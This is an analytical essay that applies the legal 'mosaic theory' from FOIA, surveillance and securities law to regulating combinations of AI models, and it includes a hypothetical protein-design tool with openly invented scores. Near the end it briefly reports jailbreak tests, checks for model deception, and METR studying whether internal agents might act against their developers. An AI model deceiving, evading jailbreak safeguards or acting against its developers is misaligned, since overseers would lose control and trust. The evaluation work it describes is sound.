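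Pozen also thinks courts give the metaphor too much importance. People always combine new information with what they already know, so every FOIA case is to some extent a mosaic case. He thinks judges should examine mosaic claims as they would any other claim of harm.

### From a fact to a reason for secrecy

In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jameel Jaffer (2010), then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, calls the theory uncontroversial as a description of the world but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. Small facts sometimes become significant together, but it doesn't follow that a particular fact should stay secret, or that a judge should accept an agency's word for it.

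To make a decision based on the description, an official would need to know how likely someone is to make the combination, how much harm it would do and what the public would lose through secrecy. That loss can be considerable. *Rays of Sunlight in a Shadow War* (Kreimer, 2007) examines four cases in which opponents of the government's counterterrorism policies tried to expose its conduct. FOIA was central to all four, but Kreimer adds that it worked only as part of a broader system that included honest civil servants and persistent campaigners.

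Pallitto (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, argues that the government also benefits from the idea in two opposite ways, using it both to restrict what the public can piece together and to justify gathering more information itself. Pallitto concludes that courts can and should limit both uses. The two uses aren't strictly inconsistent, since a government can fear what others piece together while doing the same itself. But both assume that combining information is valuable, which is as true for voters and journalists as for spies.

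### What the judge did differently in Gerstein

By 2005, according to Pozen, the government had lost on a mosaic claim in only one FOIA case, *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. A reporter had asked for summary statistics on the use of Section 213 of the Patriot Act, which lets investigators search without immediately notifying the target. The government replied that adversaries who learned how often and in what pattern the FBI used these searches could adjust their behaviour to avoid them.

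The court acknowledged that judges generally defer to agencies, but it analysed the claim for itself and found it too weak. Pozen thought that other courts could use the decision as a template. The claim was weak because a total doesn't reveal whether the FBI will search a particular person's home, and a suspect who doesn't know about a search can't react to it in time. The *Halkin* example is different because each plaintiff's answer could help identify a particular communications route.

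The judge in *Gerstein* asked what an adversary would do differently after reading the statistics, a question that didn't require knowing more about intelligence than the FBI. A regulator could similarly ask anyone who objects to an AI model's release to describe an attack that becomes possible only once the model is available. This test is hard to meet when another component the attack needs doesn't exist yet, because the description would be partly a forecast.

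### Do agencies see more of the picture?

The best defence of judicial deference is that an intelligence agency knows better than a judge what its adversaries are looking for, what they already have and which items would help them most. In *Sims*, the Supreme Court also pointed out that sources may stop cooperating if they think a judge might later reveal their names. A judge who wrongly allows secrecy can sometimes order disclosure later, but a mistaken release can't be undone.

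Pozen agrees that courts should defer, but not to the point of "abdicating their review role". A judge can respect a plausible argument and still reject one that doesn't describe a realistic threat. Congress took a similar position in 1974, when it amended FOIA to let courts decide afresh whether officials had properly classified a record, over President Ford's objection that judges lacked the expertise.

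Courts rarely use this power fully. They generally accept an agency's written explanation if it is "logical and plausible". Perlin graded the explanations that agencies submitted in cases about classified records and compared the grades with the results. Courts upheld the government's claim 76.2% of the time even when the explanation was substandard, and the quality of the explanation had no statistically significant effect on who won.

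The 76.2% is not the government's overall success rate, and it doesn't show that three-quarters of the records should have been public, because an agency can have a good reason for secrecy and explain it badly. The study also covers all claims about classified information, not just mosaic claims, and Pozen noted that the government does very well in all kinds of national security cases. Still, if bad explanations succeed about as often as good ones, agencies have little reason to write good ones, and even less in mosaic cases, where a vague explanation is harder to disprove.

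Perlin proposes that agencies state the probability of harm when they make these claims. This would partly answer Pozen's point about falsifiability. If an agency gave a 90% chance of harm for each of 100 records and a court released ten of them, about nine should lead to some harm. If none did, judges would have reason to discount the agency's next estimate. The check would be slow and imperfect, because some harm stays hidden and courts would probably release the least dangerous records first, but agencies that exaggerate now face almost no such check.

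In a FOIA case, deferring to the agency leads to more secrecy, because the agency knows most about the record and usually wants to keep it secret. An AI developer usually knows most about its own model but wants to release it, so deferring to the developer would lead to more releases. The developer also knows little about other companies' unreleased models, which limits its ability to judge the risks of combining them with its own. A government evaluator with access to several companies' models might understand those risks better than any developer or judge, so its claim to deference would be stronger on combinations than on anything else.

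### Operation Mosaic and the Shapiro cases

The FBI once tried to test the theory in a project called Operation Mosaic, which examined whether people could piece together the records it had released. Such a test is useful because if skilled analysts can't identify an informant or reconstruct a method from a large set of released files, the fear of a mosaic becomes less convincing, at least for those files.

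The FBI made an unusually broad version of the argument against Ryan Shapiro, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied its treatment of animal-rights activists and whose many requests covered about 350,000 documents. Earlier claims had mostly concerned specific documents, but the FBI claimed that Shapiro's requests as a whole formed a mosaic, and that releasing the records could irreparably damage national security (Boing Boing, 2013, citing an article by the journalist Will Potter).

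When a claim is about one person's requests, it matters who makes them. Someone who asked for only one of the same files might get it, and several people could divide the requests among themselves. The trial judge had raised this difficulty in *Taylor v. Department of the Army*.

Shapiro also asked for the FBI's search slips, which record how staff looked for files in response to earlier FOIA requests. The FBI refused to release any slip from the previous 25 years. Withholding only the sensitive slips would reveal which ones they were, and a blanket refusal avoids that. A federal trial court nevertheless rejected the policy in 2016 because the slips as a class didn't reveal any law enforcement techniques, procedures or guidelines.

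The next year the same court accepted a narrower claim. It let the FBI withhold slips from requests that the bureau had answered by saying it had no records, because the slips were part of a "complex mosaic" connected with continuing operations against domestic terrorism. The Department of Justice's FOIA guide presents the two rulings together. Together they allow an agency to withhold a defined group of records for a stated reason, but not everything of the same type. An AI regulator who followed them could restrict models with a particular ability that completes a known attack, but could not restrict all open-weight models because some might have such an ability.

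Shapiro then asked for records of the FBI's own thinking about mosaic theory and its use in FOIA cases. The FBI's first list of files included several that it later excluded, saying they were unrelated to the request. A trial court accepted this, but in *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019) the D.C. Circuit reversed because the FBI had not adequately explained the exclusion. The court didn't decide whether the theory was valid, but the ruling shows that the same appeals court that deferred so heavily in *Halkin* will sometimes require the government to give reasons.

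Other courts have recently accepted specific mosaic claims fairly readily. The Department of Justice guide lists a 2021 decision that allowed the Secret Service to withhold how many staff accompanied someone on a protected trip. One number would reveal little, but numbers from many trips could show where protection was weakest. In another 2021 case, the FBI withheld records of how its agents had impersonated documentary filmmakers. The public already knew about the technique, but details of when, where and how often the FBI used it could help criminals recognise it. In both cases, the government's claim was narrower than in *North Jersey* because it identified the method at risk and explained what the withheld information would add.

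### Artificial intelligence as a new piece-finder

AI makes the mosaic argument more plausible because a language model can read thousands of released records, match names and dates across them, and suggest what a blacked-out passage probably contains. One person may now be able to do in an afternoon what once took a team of analysts months. The Defense Department already asks the people who classify its information whether AI could aggregate the data they are considering.

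The judges in *Halkin* made much the same argument about computers in 1978. Courts have also long assumed that foreign intelligence services are skilled at combining small clues. If an agency already assumed such an expert reader when it decided to release a record, AI gives it less reason to reassess the risk from that reader. AI makes a larger difference to people who never had a team of analysts, such as a criminal trying to identify a witness or a small group planning an attack. It also helps journalists and historians combine records, so public records become more useful as well as more dangerous.

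AI could also make mosaic claims easier to test. An agency could give a model all the related public records and ask it to identify, say, a confidential source, then repeat the test with the disputed record added. A rise from 5 successes in 100 attempts to 60 would be good evidence for withholding the record, while a rise from 5 to 6 would give a judge reason to be sceptical. The test measures the record's marginal risk, with the public records as the baseline set.

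A low score wouldn't prove the record was safe. An adversary may have private information that the test leaves out, and a later model may find a connection that the tested one missed. An agency could also design the test badly or choose which results to report. But the court would have a result that another expert could check, perhaps in private if the details were secret, and the agency would have to say in advance what it feared someone might discover.

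## How do surveillance law and securities law decide which pieces to add together?

US courts and securities regulators have both had to decide when harmless pieces add up to a harmful whole, and they reached nearly opposite answers. In surveillance cases, some judges held that police acts that individually need no warrant may need one when combined. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made combining unnecessary for phone location records by protecting even a few hours of them. Securities regulators mostly refuse to add pieces together, so a company that tells an analyst an unimportant fact isn't responsible for what the analyst works out from it.

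### From a car tracker to phone records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. If a police act counts as a search, officers usually need a warrant from a judge. Since the 1960s, the main test for a search has been whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

Judges traditionally apply this test one step at a time, as the law professor Orin Kerr (2012) explains in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court considers each act separately. If no step is a search, the sequence isn't one either.

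The D.C. Circuit departed from this in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Police suspected Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner, of running a cocaine ring, and they put a GPS tracker on the car he drove. It reported the car's position every seven seconds while the car was moving, producing over 2,000 pages of data in 28 days. The officers had a warrant, but they installed the tracker a day late and outside the area the warrant covered. At trial the prosecution relied on *United States v. Knotts*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision that let police follow a car on public roads with a radio beeper, since anyone could have watched the car go by.

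Judge Douglas Ginsburg answered that a stranger might see any one of Jones's trips but would almost certainly not see a whole month of them. The month of trips also revealed more than the trips did separately. A woman's visit to a gynaecologist reveals little by itself, but a visit to a baby shop a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant. Ginsburg therefore held that the 28 days of tracking, taken together, were a search. He noted that the government makes the same argument when it withholds national security records.

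When the Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. The majority relied on the physical trespass of putting a device on the car, so it didn't need to consider the car's movements in combination. But five justices, in two opinions, supported some form of adding the movements together. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, thought that people don't expect the police to record a car's every movement for a very long time. He said the police had "surely" crossed the line before four weeks, but he didn't say where the line was. Justice Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to collect and combine their movements in a way that lets it learn their beliefs and habits more or less at will.

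*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning to phones. Police investigating a series of shop robberies obtained records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, each placing the phone within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, because they exposed the whole of a person's movements. It left open whether police could obtain less than seven days of records without a warrant.

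### Kerr's questions

Kerr, who gave the mosaic theory of the Fourth Amendment its name, thinks courts should reject it. A court that adds police acts together must answer questions that don't arise when it judges each act separately, and a regulator who added model releases together would face similar questions.

1. What is the standard? Ginsburg compared the surveillance with what a stranger could see, Alito with what people expect of the police, and Sotomayor with the power it gave the government. Kerr also asks whether collecting the data is enough or whether someone must analyse it. A regulator would have to decide whether models count together as soon as someone could combine them, or only once someone has.
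2. How long? A tracker might be on for only one hour a day for 28 days. Or the police might follow a suspect for five days, give up, and return a few years later for three more. For AI, the question is whether a model released three years ago still counts alongside this year's.
3. Which methods count? The police also watched Jones in person and obtained his phone's location records. Kerr asks whether six days of GPS, three of phone records and one of watching make ten days or only six. The regulator would have to say which models, adapters and tools belong in the sum, and whether a weak model counts as much as a strong one.
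4. Whose acts belong together? State police might track someone for five days and federal agents for another five, perhaps without knowing about each other. Likewise, a developer might have to count only its own releases or its rivals' as well.
5. What is the remedy? If the limit is seven days and the police track someone for ten, a court could exclude all the evidence or only the last three days of it. A regulator could similarly act against every developer in a dangerous combination or only against the last one to release.

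Kerr doubts that courts could answer such questions before the technology changed. The beepers the Supreme Court considered in 1983 were obsolete by 2012. AI models go out of date much faster, so a regulator that took three years to decide how to count two models together would probably be ruling on models that few people still used.

Under the traditional approach, courts treat a police technique as always a search or never one. Kerr calls the mosaic theory an awkward halfway measure because it makes a technique a search only sometimes. Where new technology threatens privacy, he would have judges rule that a particular step is always a search, following *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the Supreme Court extended the Fourth Amendment to listening in on a phone call.

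### What defenders reply

The early replies did little to answer Kerr's objection. One group of scholars wrote that resolving such puzzles "is why we have judges". Several law professors signed a brief in *Jones* pointing out that judges already apply vague standards elsewhere in search law. Kerr responded that people who propose a rule should be able to say how it works.

Christopher Slobogin came closest to doing so. His model statute set different requirements for different kinds and lengths of surveillance, using periods such as 20 minutes and 48 hours. Kerr objects that this is legislation and doesn't explain what the Constitution requires. This objection matters less for AI, where a legislature can choose a workable number without deriving it from a constitutional principle.

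After *Carpenter*, defenders of the mosaic theory could point to court decisions. Tokson's *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* reports a preliminary count from 2020, based on about 550 decisions that cite the case. In 139 of them, the court newly decided whether something was a search. Seventy-one of those courts considered how much data the police had gathered. The other 68 decided on different grounds or gave little reasoning, and none rejected considering the amount. Including the few opinions that discuss the mosaic theory by name, Tokson counts about 73 in favour and three against, two of which came from the same case.

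The 68 other decisions make the count less one-sided than it sounds, and Tokson accepts that some judges may dislike the theory without rejecting it. The count mostly concerns what Tokson calls the weak form of the theory, in which a court considers how much of one kind of data the police collected. In the strong form, a court would add together everything the government knows about a person. If the government already knew that John sees a podiatrist and eats pretzels, checking his utility records might count as a search. Tokson thinks courts should keep the weak form and reject the strong one as too hard to administer.

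The weak form suits cumulative harm from many similar AI releases, but harm from combining models requires the strong form, because the capable model and the weak model contribute different things. The 73 decisions therefore give little support to a rule that adds different kinds of models together, and even a defender of the theory thinks such a rule would be very difficult to apply.

Tokson dismisses the difficulty of drawing lines as common to almost every area of law, but courts that counted days reached different answers. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a law student's survey of decisions after *Carpenter*, describes one court that let police obtain two days of phone records without a warrant. Another held that three days required a warrant because the difference between three days and seven was trivial. By the same reasoning, a later court could find the difference between two days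 and three trivial too.

### Looking for the line in the data

Bellovin's *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) summarises his research with three colleagues. They used published work on machine learning to ask whether a series of locations reveals more than the individual locations do and, if so, how long the series must be.

They answered yes to the first question because earlier experiments had predicted people's ethnicity, and whether they had a partner, from location data alone. On the second, they tentatively proposed a line at about one week. They relied on one study that found people's movements are potentially 93% predictable on average, with little variation between people, and another that found a person's current location is a good guide to where they will be exactly a week later.

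The evidence for the first answer is much better than the evidence for the week. A week may be long enough to learn someone's routine, but that isn't the same as learning a secret, and a single trip to a clinic can reveal more than a month of commuting. Bellovin acknowledges that nobody had tested whether software could detect the most sensitive visits, and that better experiments might move the one-week line. *Carpenter* later settled on seven days too, but only because the police had ordered one of the phone companies to hand over seven days of records.

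The approach could still be useful for AI. A researcher could add models to an attacker's set one at a time and measure the attack's success after each addition. A sudden jump in success would be better evidence of a dangerous combination than any fixed number of models. But the jump would depend on the task and on the order in which the researcher added the models, so a result for one attack might be weak evidence about another.

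### *Chatrie v. United States*

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June, the Supreme Court returned to the question that *Carpenter* had left open. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its records for phones that had been near the building at the time.

Google first gave the police an hour of anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres. The police then received two hours of movements for nine of them, including movements outside that circle, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, to within around 20 metres. The records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 points a day and were far less precise.

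The government argued that obtaining two hours of data reveals too little about someone's life to count as a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, disagreed because even a single visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private. More fundamentally, she wrote, the Court had never waited until an intrusion "goes too far" before applying the Fourth Amendment. It applied the Amendment in *Katz*, where the police had recorded only 18 minutes of calls.

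Kagan added that a short period limits the police much less when they can choose it afterwards from a record of everywhere a person has been. She also raised some of the same difficulties as Kerr. If the limit were six hours, an officer might ask for the morning's records and then, after a half-hour gap, for the afternoon's. State and federal investigators might each claim the full six hours. The Court treated these problems as a further reason not to have a minimum and didn't try to solve them.

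The Court left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the ruling, because courts usually admit evidence that the police obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith. Google has since moved Location History onto users' devices, where this kind of warrant can't reach it. But many other apps collect location data, and the police will now normally need a warrant to get it.

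### Did the Court stop adding up?

Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the case may end the mosaic theory in practice, because if collecting two hours of location data is already a search, a court has little left to add up. Crocker and Lynch (2026), in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data*, also emphasise that the ruling covers even short-term surveillance. On this reading, judges no longer ask how much location data the police took, only whether it came from a phone.

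The justices didn't say they were abandoning the theory, and none used the word "mosaic". Kagan relied heavily on *Carpenter*, including its concern for the whole of a person's movements. In *Jones*, the concurring justices added up what the police collected. In *Chatrie*, the majority instead considered everything the database could reveal, decided that such records deserve protection, and then protected even a small part of them.

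*The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* described *Carpenter* as a test with two steps. The first is whether a type of data could, in bulk, reveal someone's private life, and the second is whether the police took enough of it to do so. For phone location data, *Chatrie* has since kept the first step and dropped the second. Courts may still add observations together for other methods, such as cameras on public streets, where a single observation is probably still not a search.

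The result is close to what Kerr recommended in 2012, when he urged courts to always treat certain steps as searches. But *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the government in *Chatrie* itself.

A rule based on the kind of data still needs a boundary. Justice Alito, who had distinguished short-term from long-term tracking in *Jones*, dissented in *Chatrie*. He asked why phone locations should be protected when bank records, which can reveal just as much, are not, and whether Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments should be. Justice Gorsuch agreed that the police had conducted a search, but only because he considered the data Chatrie's property. He asked why two hours of digital tracking invades privacy when two hours of being followed by an officer doesn't. Kagan's best answer is that an officer has to choose whom to follow in advance, whereas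 the database covers everyone and includes their past movements.

A regulator could follow the same approach with AI by identifying an ability that is dangerous in many combinations and reviewing every model that has it, however little each one adds. That would avoid most of Kerr's questions, but the regulator would have to define the ability, and a broad definition would cover many harmless models. *Chatrie* is easier to accept because the police can still get the data if they have a good enough reason. Banning every model in the category would be much harsher.

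### Regulation FD

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", in August 2000 because some companies had been giving important news to favoured analysts and large investors before everyone else. Under the rule, a company that deliberately tells such people something material must tell the public at the same time, and one that does so by accident must promptly tell the public. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in light of the other information available.

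When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that a company may give an analyst an immaterial fact even if, unknown to the company, the analyst can combine it with other information to learn something material. Suppose an analyst has counted the lorries leaving a factory and studied its suppliers' prices. The company, unaware of this research, mentions that the factory runs two shifts a day, and the analyst realises that sales will be much lower than investors expect. The company has not broken the rule.

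A company can't use this freedom to leak a secret in parts. If its expected total sales are material, it can't privately give an analyst the figures for each of its ten regions and claim that none of them matters. The SEC therefore adds the pieces together when one company has divided up its own material information. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that split a dangerous system into a model and an add-on and released them a week apart. Under a rule like Regulation FD, that developer would be responsible for the combined system, but two unconnected developers whose models happened to be dangerous together would not.

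One reason to spare the company is that it can't know what an analyst has already found out. This reason applies only partly to AI. A developer can't see an attacker's private tools or next year's models, but it can download the leading open-weight models and test its own model with them. Once a test reveals a dangerous pairing, the developer can no longer say it didn't know about the combination.

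The SEC also wanted analysts to keep doing this work, because skilled analysts help investors by drawing conclusions that most of them would miss. This reason doesn't apply to dangerous capabilities, because nobody wants to reward an attacker for finding out which models work well together.

Securities law's test of importance doesn't transfer well to AI models either. A fact that means something only to an expert is immaterial under Regulation FD, because the SEC asks what would matter to a reasonable investor. A regulator that judged models by what an ordinary user could do with them would miss a combination that only a skilled attacker could find, and one such attacker may be enough to cause a disaster.

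Mistakes are also easier to correct in the stock market. If a company has told one analyst too much, it can remove the unfair advantage by telling everyone else. Releasing a dangerous model more widely would instead give more attackers the missing component. Regulation FD also lets a company share material facts with people who agree to keep them confidential. That exception suits AI better, because a developer can similarly give a model to vetted testers or defenders without releasing it to everyone.

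Another difference is that the authorities can often pursue the person who combines the pieces. The hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam argued that he based his trades on a mosaic of legitimate research, but the evidence included recorded calls with people who gave him inside information, and a jury convicted him in 2011. Investigators can trace stock trades to an account. An attacker who runs open models on a private computer may be much harder to identify.

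The reason that transfers best is the fear that companies would tell analysts very little if they had to answer for every conclusion an analyst might reach. The SEC sued the software company Siebel Systems over remarks its finance chief had made in private meetings, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2005. The judge thought the SEC had examined the executive's wording too closely, and that such scrutiny would discourage companies from speaking at all. Developers who had to answer for every possible combination of models would have a similar reason to withhold most of their models, including ones that defenders need.

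## What would a workable test for combinations contain?

A regulator who wants to restrict an AI model because of what it could do alongside others should have to name the combination, show by experiment that the model adds something to it, and explain how the restriction would prevent the harm. None of the main company frameworks or laws contains all of these requirements, but a test could be built from secrecy law and research on combining models. It would decide some cases fairly clearly, but it works much less well when the danger depends on laboratory work that nobody can safely test, or on models that don't exist yet.

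### Six requirements

Researchers have proposed some of these requirements for AI. The others come from law by analogy.

1. Name the combination and describe how it would cause harm. The procedure that Kapoor and colleagues designed for marginal risk already starts with a description of the threat. In law, the best model is the judge's question in *Gerstein* about what an adversary would do differently.
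2. Show that the combination can do something that neither its parts nor the baseline set can do. Jones and colleagues provide the experimental method, including the single-model controls. The compilation standard in the classification rules is similar.
3. Restrict the key piece that attackers would find hardest to replace. This applies Quist's key-piece principle to AI by analogy.
4. Don't withhold what attackers can readily get elsewhere. Research on marginal risk supports this, and so does the *Marchetti* ruling on facts that were already public.
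5. Set an expiry date, and test again when a named kind of model appears. Jones and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both propose re-testing. The expiry date comes from the classification rules.
6. Let an outsider check the claim by experiment. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends that third parties lead the search for misuse. The legal reason is Pozen's complaint that nobody could disprove a mosaic claim, which the FBI's Operation Mosaic at least tried to address.

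The test also has to specify who must prove what, since that largely decided the two cases on closed deportation hearings. A reasonable division would require the developer to test its model against a short published list of partner models and tools, and require a regulator to produce evidence before restricting the model because of any other combination. Naming the combination also answers one of Kerr's questions by determining which models count together.

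### A protein design tool

Suppose a university group has built an AI tool that designs new proteins and wants to publish the weights. Biologists would use the tool to develop medicines. Capable language-model agents are already public, some with open weights, and a regulator fears that people with no training in biology could have an agent run the tool for them. All the scores below are invented.

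The claim "AI could help terrorists" would not meet the first requirement. An acceptable claim would be that a novice with a public agent and this tool could get a working design for a harmful protein that they couldn't get with existing tools. Part of this is plausible, because the agents that Lee and colleagues tested ran such tools well. But a design alone harms nobody, so the regulator also has to explain how the novice would make and use the protein. A claim about trained biologists would need separate evidence, since they may not need the agent.

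The regulator meets the second requirement by comparing what novices can do with different sets of tools. The tasks use harmless proteins that are about as hard to design as the dangerous ones.

| What the novice has | Successful designs per 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| The new tool, no agent | 5 |
| An agent, no design tool | 10 |
| An agent and the best existing public tool | 55 |
| An agent and the new tool | 60 |

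The release adds only 5 points, because an agent succeeds 60 times with the new tool and already succeeds 55 times with an existing one. A regulator who left out the third row would see only the interaction between the agent and the new tool, which is 60 − 5 − 10 = 45 points, and would blame the new tool for a danger that already existed.

A five-point difference could also be chance. With 100 tasks in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points if the results are independent. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take about 780 tasks per condition. The test should also use an agent that doesn't refuse, because an attacker would choose one.

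Now suppose the best existing tool scores only 15. The release then adds 45 points, far more than chance would explain, but the test still doesn't measure how much more likely an attack has become. Researchers could make the harmless proteins in a laboratory to see whether the designs work, but they could not responsibly make a dangerous one. The mid-2025 laboratory trial is another reason for caution, because language models didn't significantly help novices complete the work. A 45-point gain in design might justify a temporary restriction, but it isn't an estimate of how many people would be harmed.

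### Choosing what to restrict

Nobody can recall the open-weight agents, so the new tool is the only model in the combination that the regulator can still keep from attackers. Publishing it with built-in safeguards probably wouldn't be enough, since Barkan and colleagues found such safeguards ineffective against current agents. The group could instead host the tool and give access to biologists whose identity and employer it has checked.

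The key piece of a combination might be DNA rather than a model. Someone who wants to make a designed protein usually needs DNA that encodes it, and many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. If those companies can reliably recognise dangerous orders, controlling the DNA would burden honest biologists less than withholding the protein-design tool. The regulator should compare these two options before choosing.

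The fourth requirement could still defeat a restriction. Suppose the group has already published its data and training method, and another laboratory could build an equivalent tool in a month for $20,000. The novice in the regulator's claim couldn't do that, but could download the tool if the other laboratory published it. "Readily" should therefore mean readily available to the attacker named in the claim, and the regulator has to estimate whether someone else is likely to publish a substitute. The Frontier Model Forum expects that agents may learn to approximate restricted tools, which makes this estimate harder.

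If the regulator restricts the tool, the restriction might last a year and then lapse unless new tests support it. It should end earlier if somebody publishes a tool that does as well on the same tasks. If the group instead publishes the weights, the regulator should repeat the test when an open-weight agent appears that is clearly better at running biological software. Because the weights would already be public, a bad result could only lead to stronger defences elsewhere.

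It would therefore help to estimate before release what a better agent could do with the tool, for example by having a trained biologist run it in the agent's place. If the biologist succeeds 95 times with the new tool and 60 times with the old one, a future agent might benefit from the new tool much more than today's agents do. This is only a rough forecast, because future agents may have different strengths from a biologist.

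Finally, an outside organisation should repeat the experiment with proteins it chooses itself. If it finds a gain of 8 points where the regulator found 45, the regulator should have to explain the difference or lift the restriction. The organisation could publish the scores and the general method while keeping sensitive details private.

| Agent with existing tool | Agent with new tool | Is a substitute coming? | Answer |
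|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 60 | Already public | Publish the weights |
| 15 | 60 | None expected | Host the tool for vetted biologists, then test again within a year |
| 15 | 60 | Probably within months | Unclear, because it depends on what defenders could do with the delay |
| 15 | 30 | None expected | Unclear, because it depends on how much added risk is acceptable |

More testing wouldn't resolve the last case. The regulator would have to weigh a 15-point gain for potential attackers against the medicines the tool might help produce, and a legislature may be better placed than a laboratory to decide how much risk is acceptable.

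### Could regulators or established companies block almost everything?

A regulator could apply a combination test too broadly, as agencies have done with the mosaic argument. The first two requirements make this harder, because a regulator who can't name the other component, or whose experiment finds no added ability, has no grounds for a restriction. In the hypothetical, the group could publish its tool given the 5-point result.

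Established companies are a more serious worry, because they could influence which combinations go on the published list. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to create their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. All three sell access to hosted models and would benefit if strict rules kept free alternatives off the market. They might not write such rules, but this incentive is a good reason not to let them choose the list alone.

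The cost of testing could also favour large companies. Running 780 tasks with the new protein tool and 780 with the old one, for each of five agents, would produce 7,800 results. A large company could easily afford this, but a university group might not. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, makes a similar point about requiring developers to test one another's models. Large companies absorb fixed costs more easily, and two dominant developers that certify each other could keep newcomers out without making anyone much safer. A public laboratory that ran the tests for small developers would remove much of this disadvantage.

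The test should also apply to hosted models. A regulator who examined only open-weight releases would ignore what hosted models can contribute to an attack, and would give the companies that sell hosted models an unfair advantage.

### Can anyone test a rival's unreleased model?

A developer normally has no access to a rival's next model. If two models that are dangerous together come out in the same month, each developer may have finished testing without seeing the other model.

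Rival developers have already cooperated on testing. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini, and that the tests were fairly easy to run. But the companies tested only models that were already public. They looked for worrying behaviour in each model, such as deception, and OpenAI said it had not attempted full threat modelling. The exercise therefore provides no evidence about what the two companies' models could do together.

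The companies also came close to a formal agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan recounts that they reached the contract stage before abandoning the deal for unknown reasons. One plausible obstacle, Ehsan suggests, is that the tester learns where a rival's model is weak and could train a cheaper model on its answers. Another is that if a company released its model despite a rival's written warning, the warning would be evidence for a future lawsuit.

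An independent evaluator avoids some of these problems because it has no competing product. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered hacking and whether the model could plan laboratory work. An evaluator with such access could also test the unreleased model in combination with a new biological tool.

Competing AI companies will sometimes give the same outside evaluator access to models that they won't give each other. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR, a non-profit, test their most capable internal models, including unreleased ones. METR was studying whether AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions, so its results don't concern attackers who combine models.

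Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to internal information. In October 2026, Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). It also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which could be a suitable outside tester for the protein tool. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

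OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and OpenAI decides whether it gets anything more, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger assignment, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's commitment.

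All four assignments concern OpenAI's own models, mainly their alignment and how well the company can monitor them. None includes testing those models together with another company's. Language models can work together by exchanging text, so evaluators could run such tests by passing answers between two secure sites. This would avoid taking either company's secret model to a competitor's site, which no company would allow. Both companies would have to agree to the tests and decide who may see the results.

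### What evaluators may publish

An outside check is much less useful if the evaluator can't explain what it found. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about this, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied that the company could not show the committee the missing material, but accepted that the redactions make METR's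 work hard for others to verify.

A combination test might need fewer redactions because its main result, the difference between two success rates, reveals little about how a company trains its models. Apollo Research's terms also offer some protection, because OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

The ban on publishing results about internal models would be a bigger obstacle. Transluce has accepted such a ban, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings. Suppose an evaluator working under similar terms found that an unreleased agent was dangerous when combined with the university group's protein tool. The agent's developer would know, but the university might publish the weights a week later, unaware of the danger. The evaluator would need permission to privately warn the other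 developer, or at least the regulator.

### What about combinations nobody has named?

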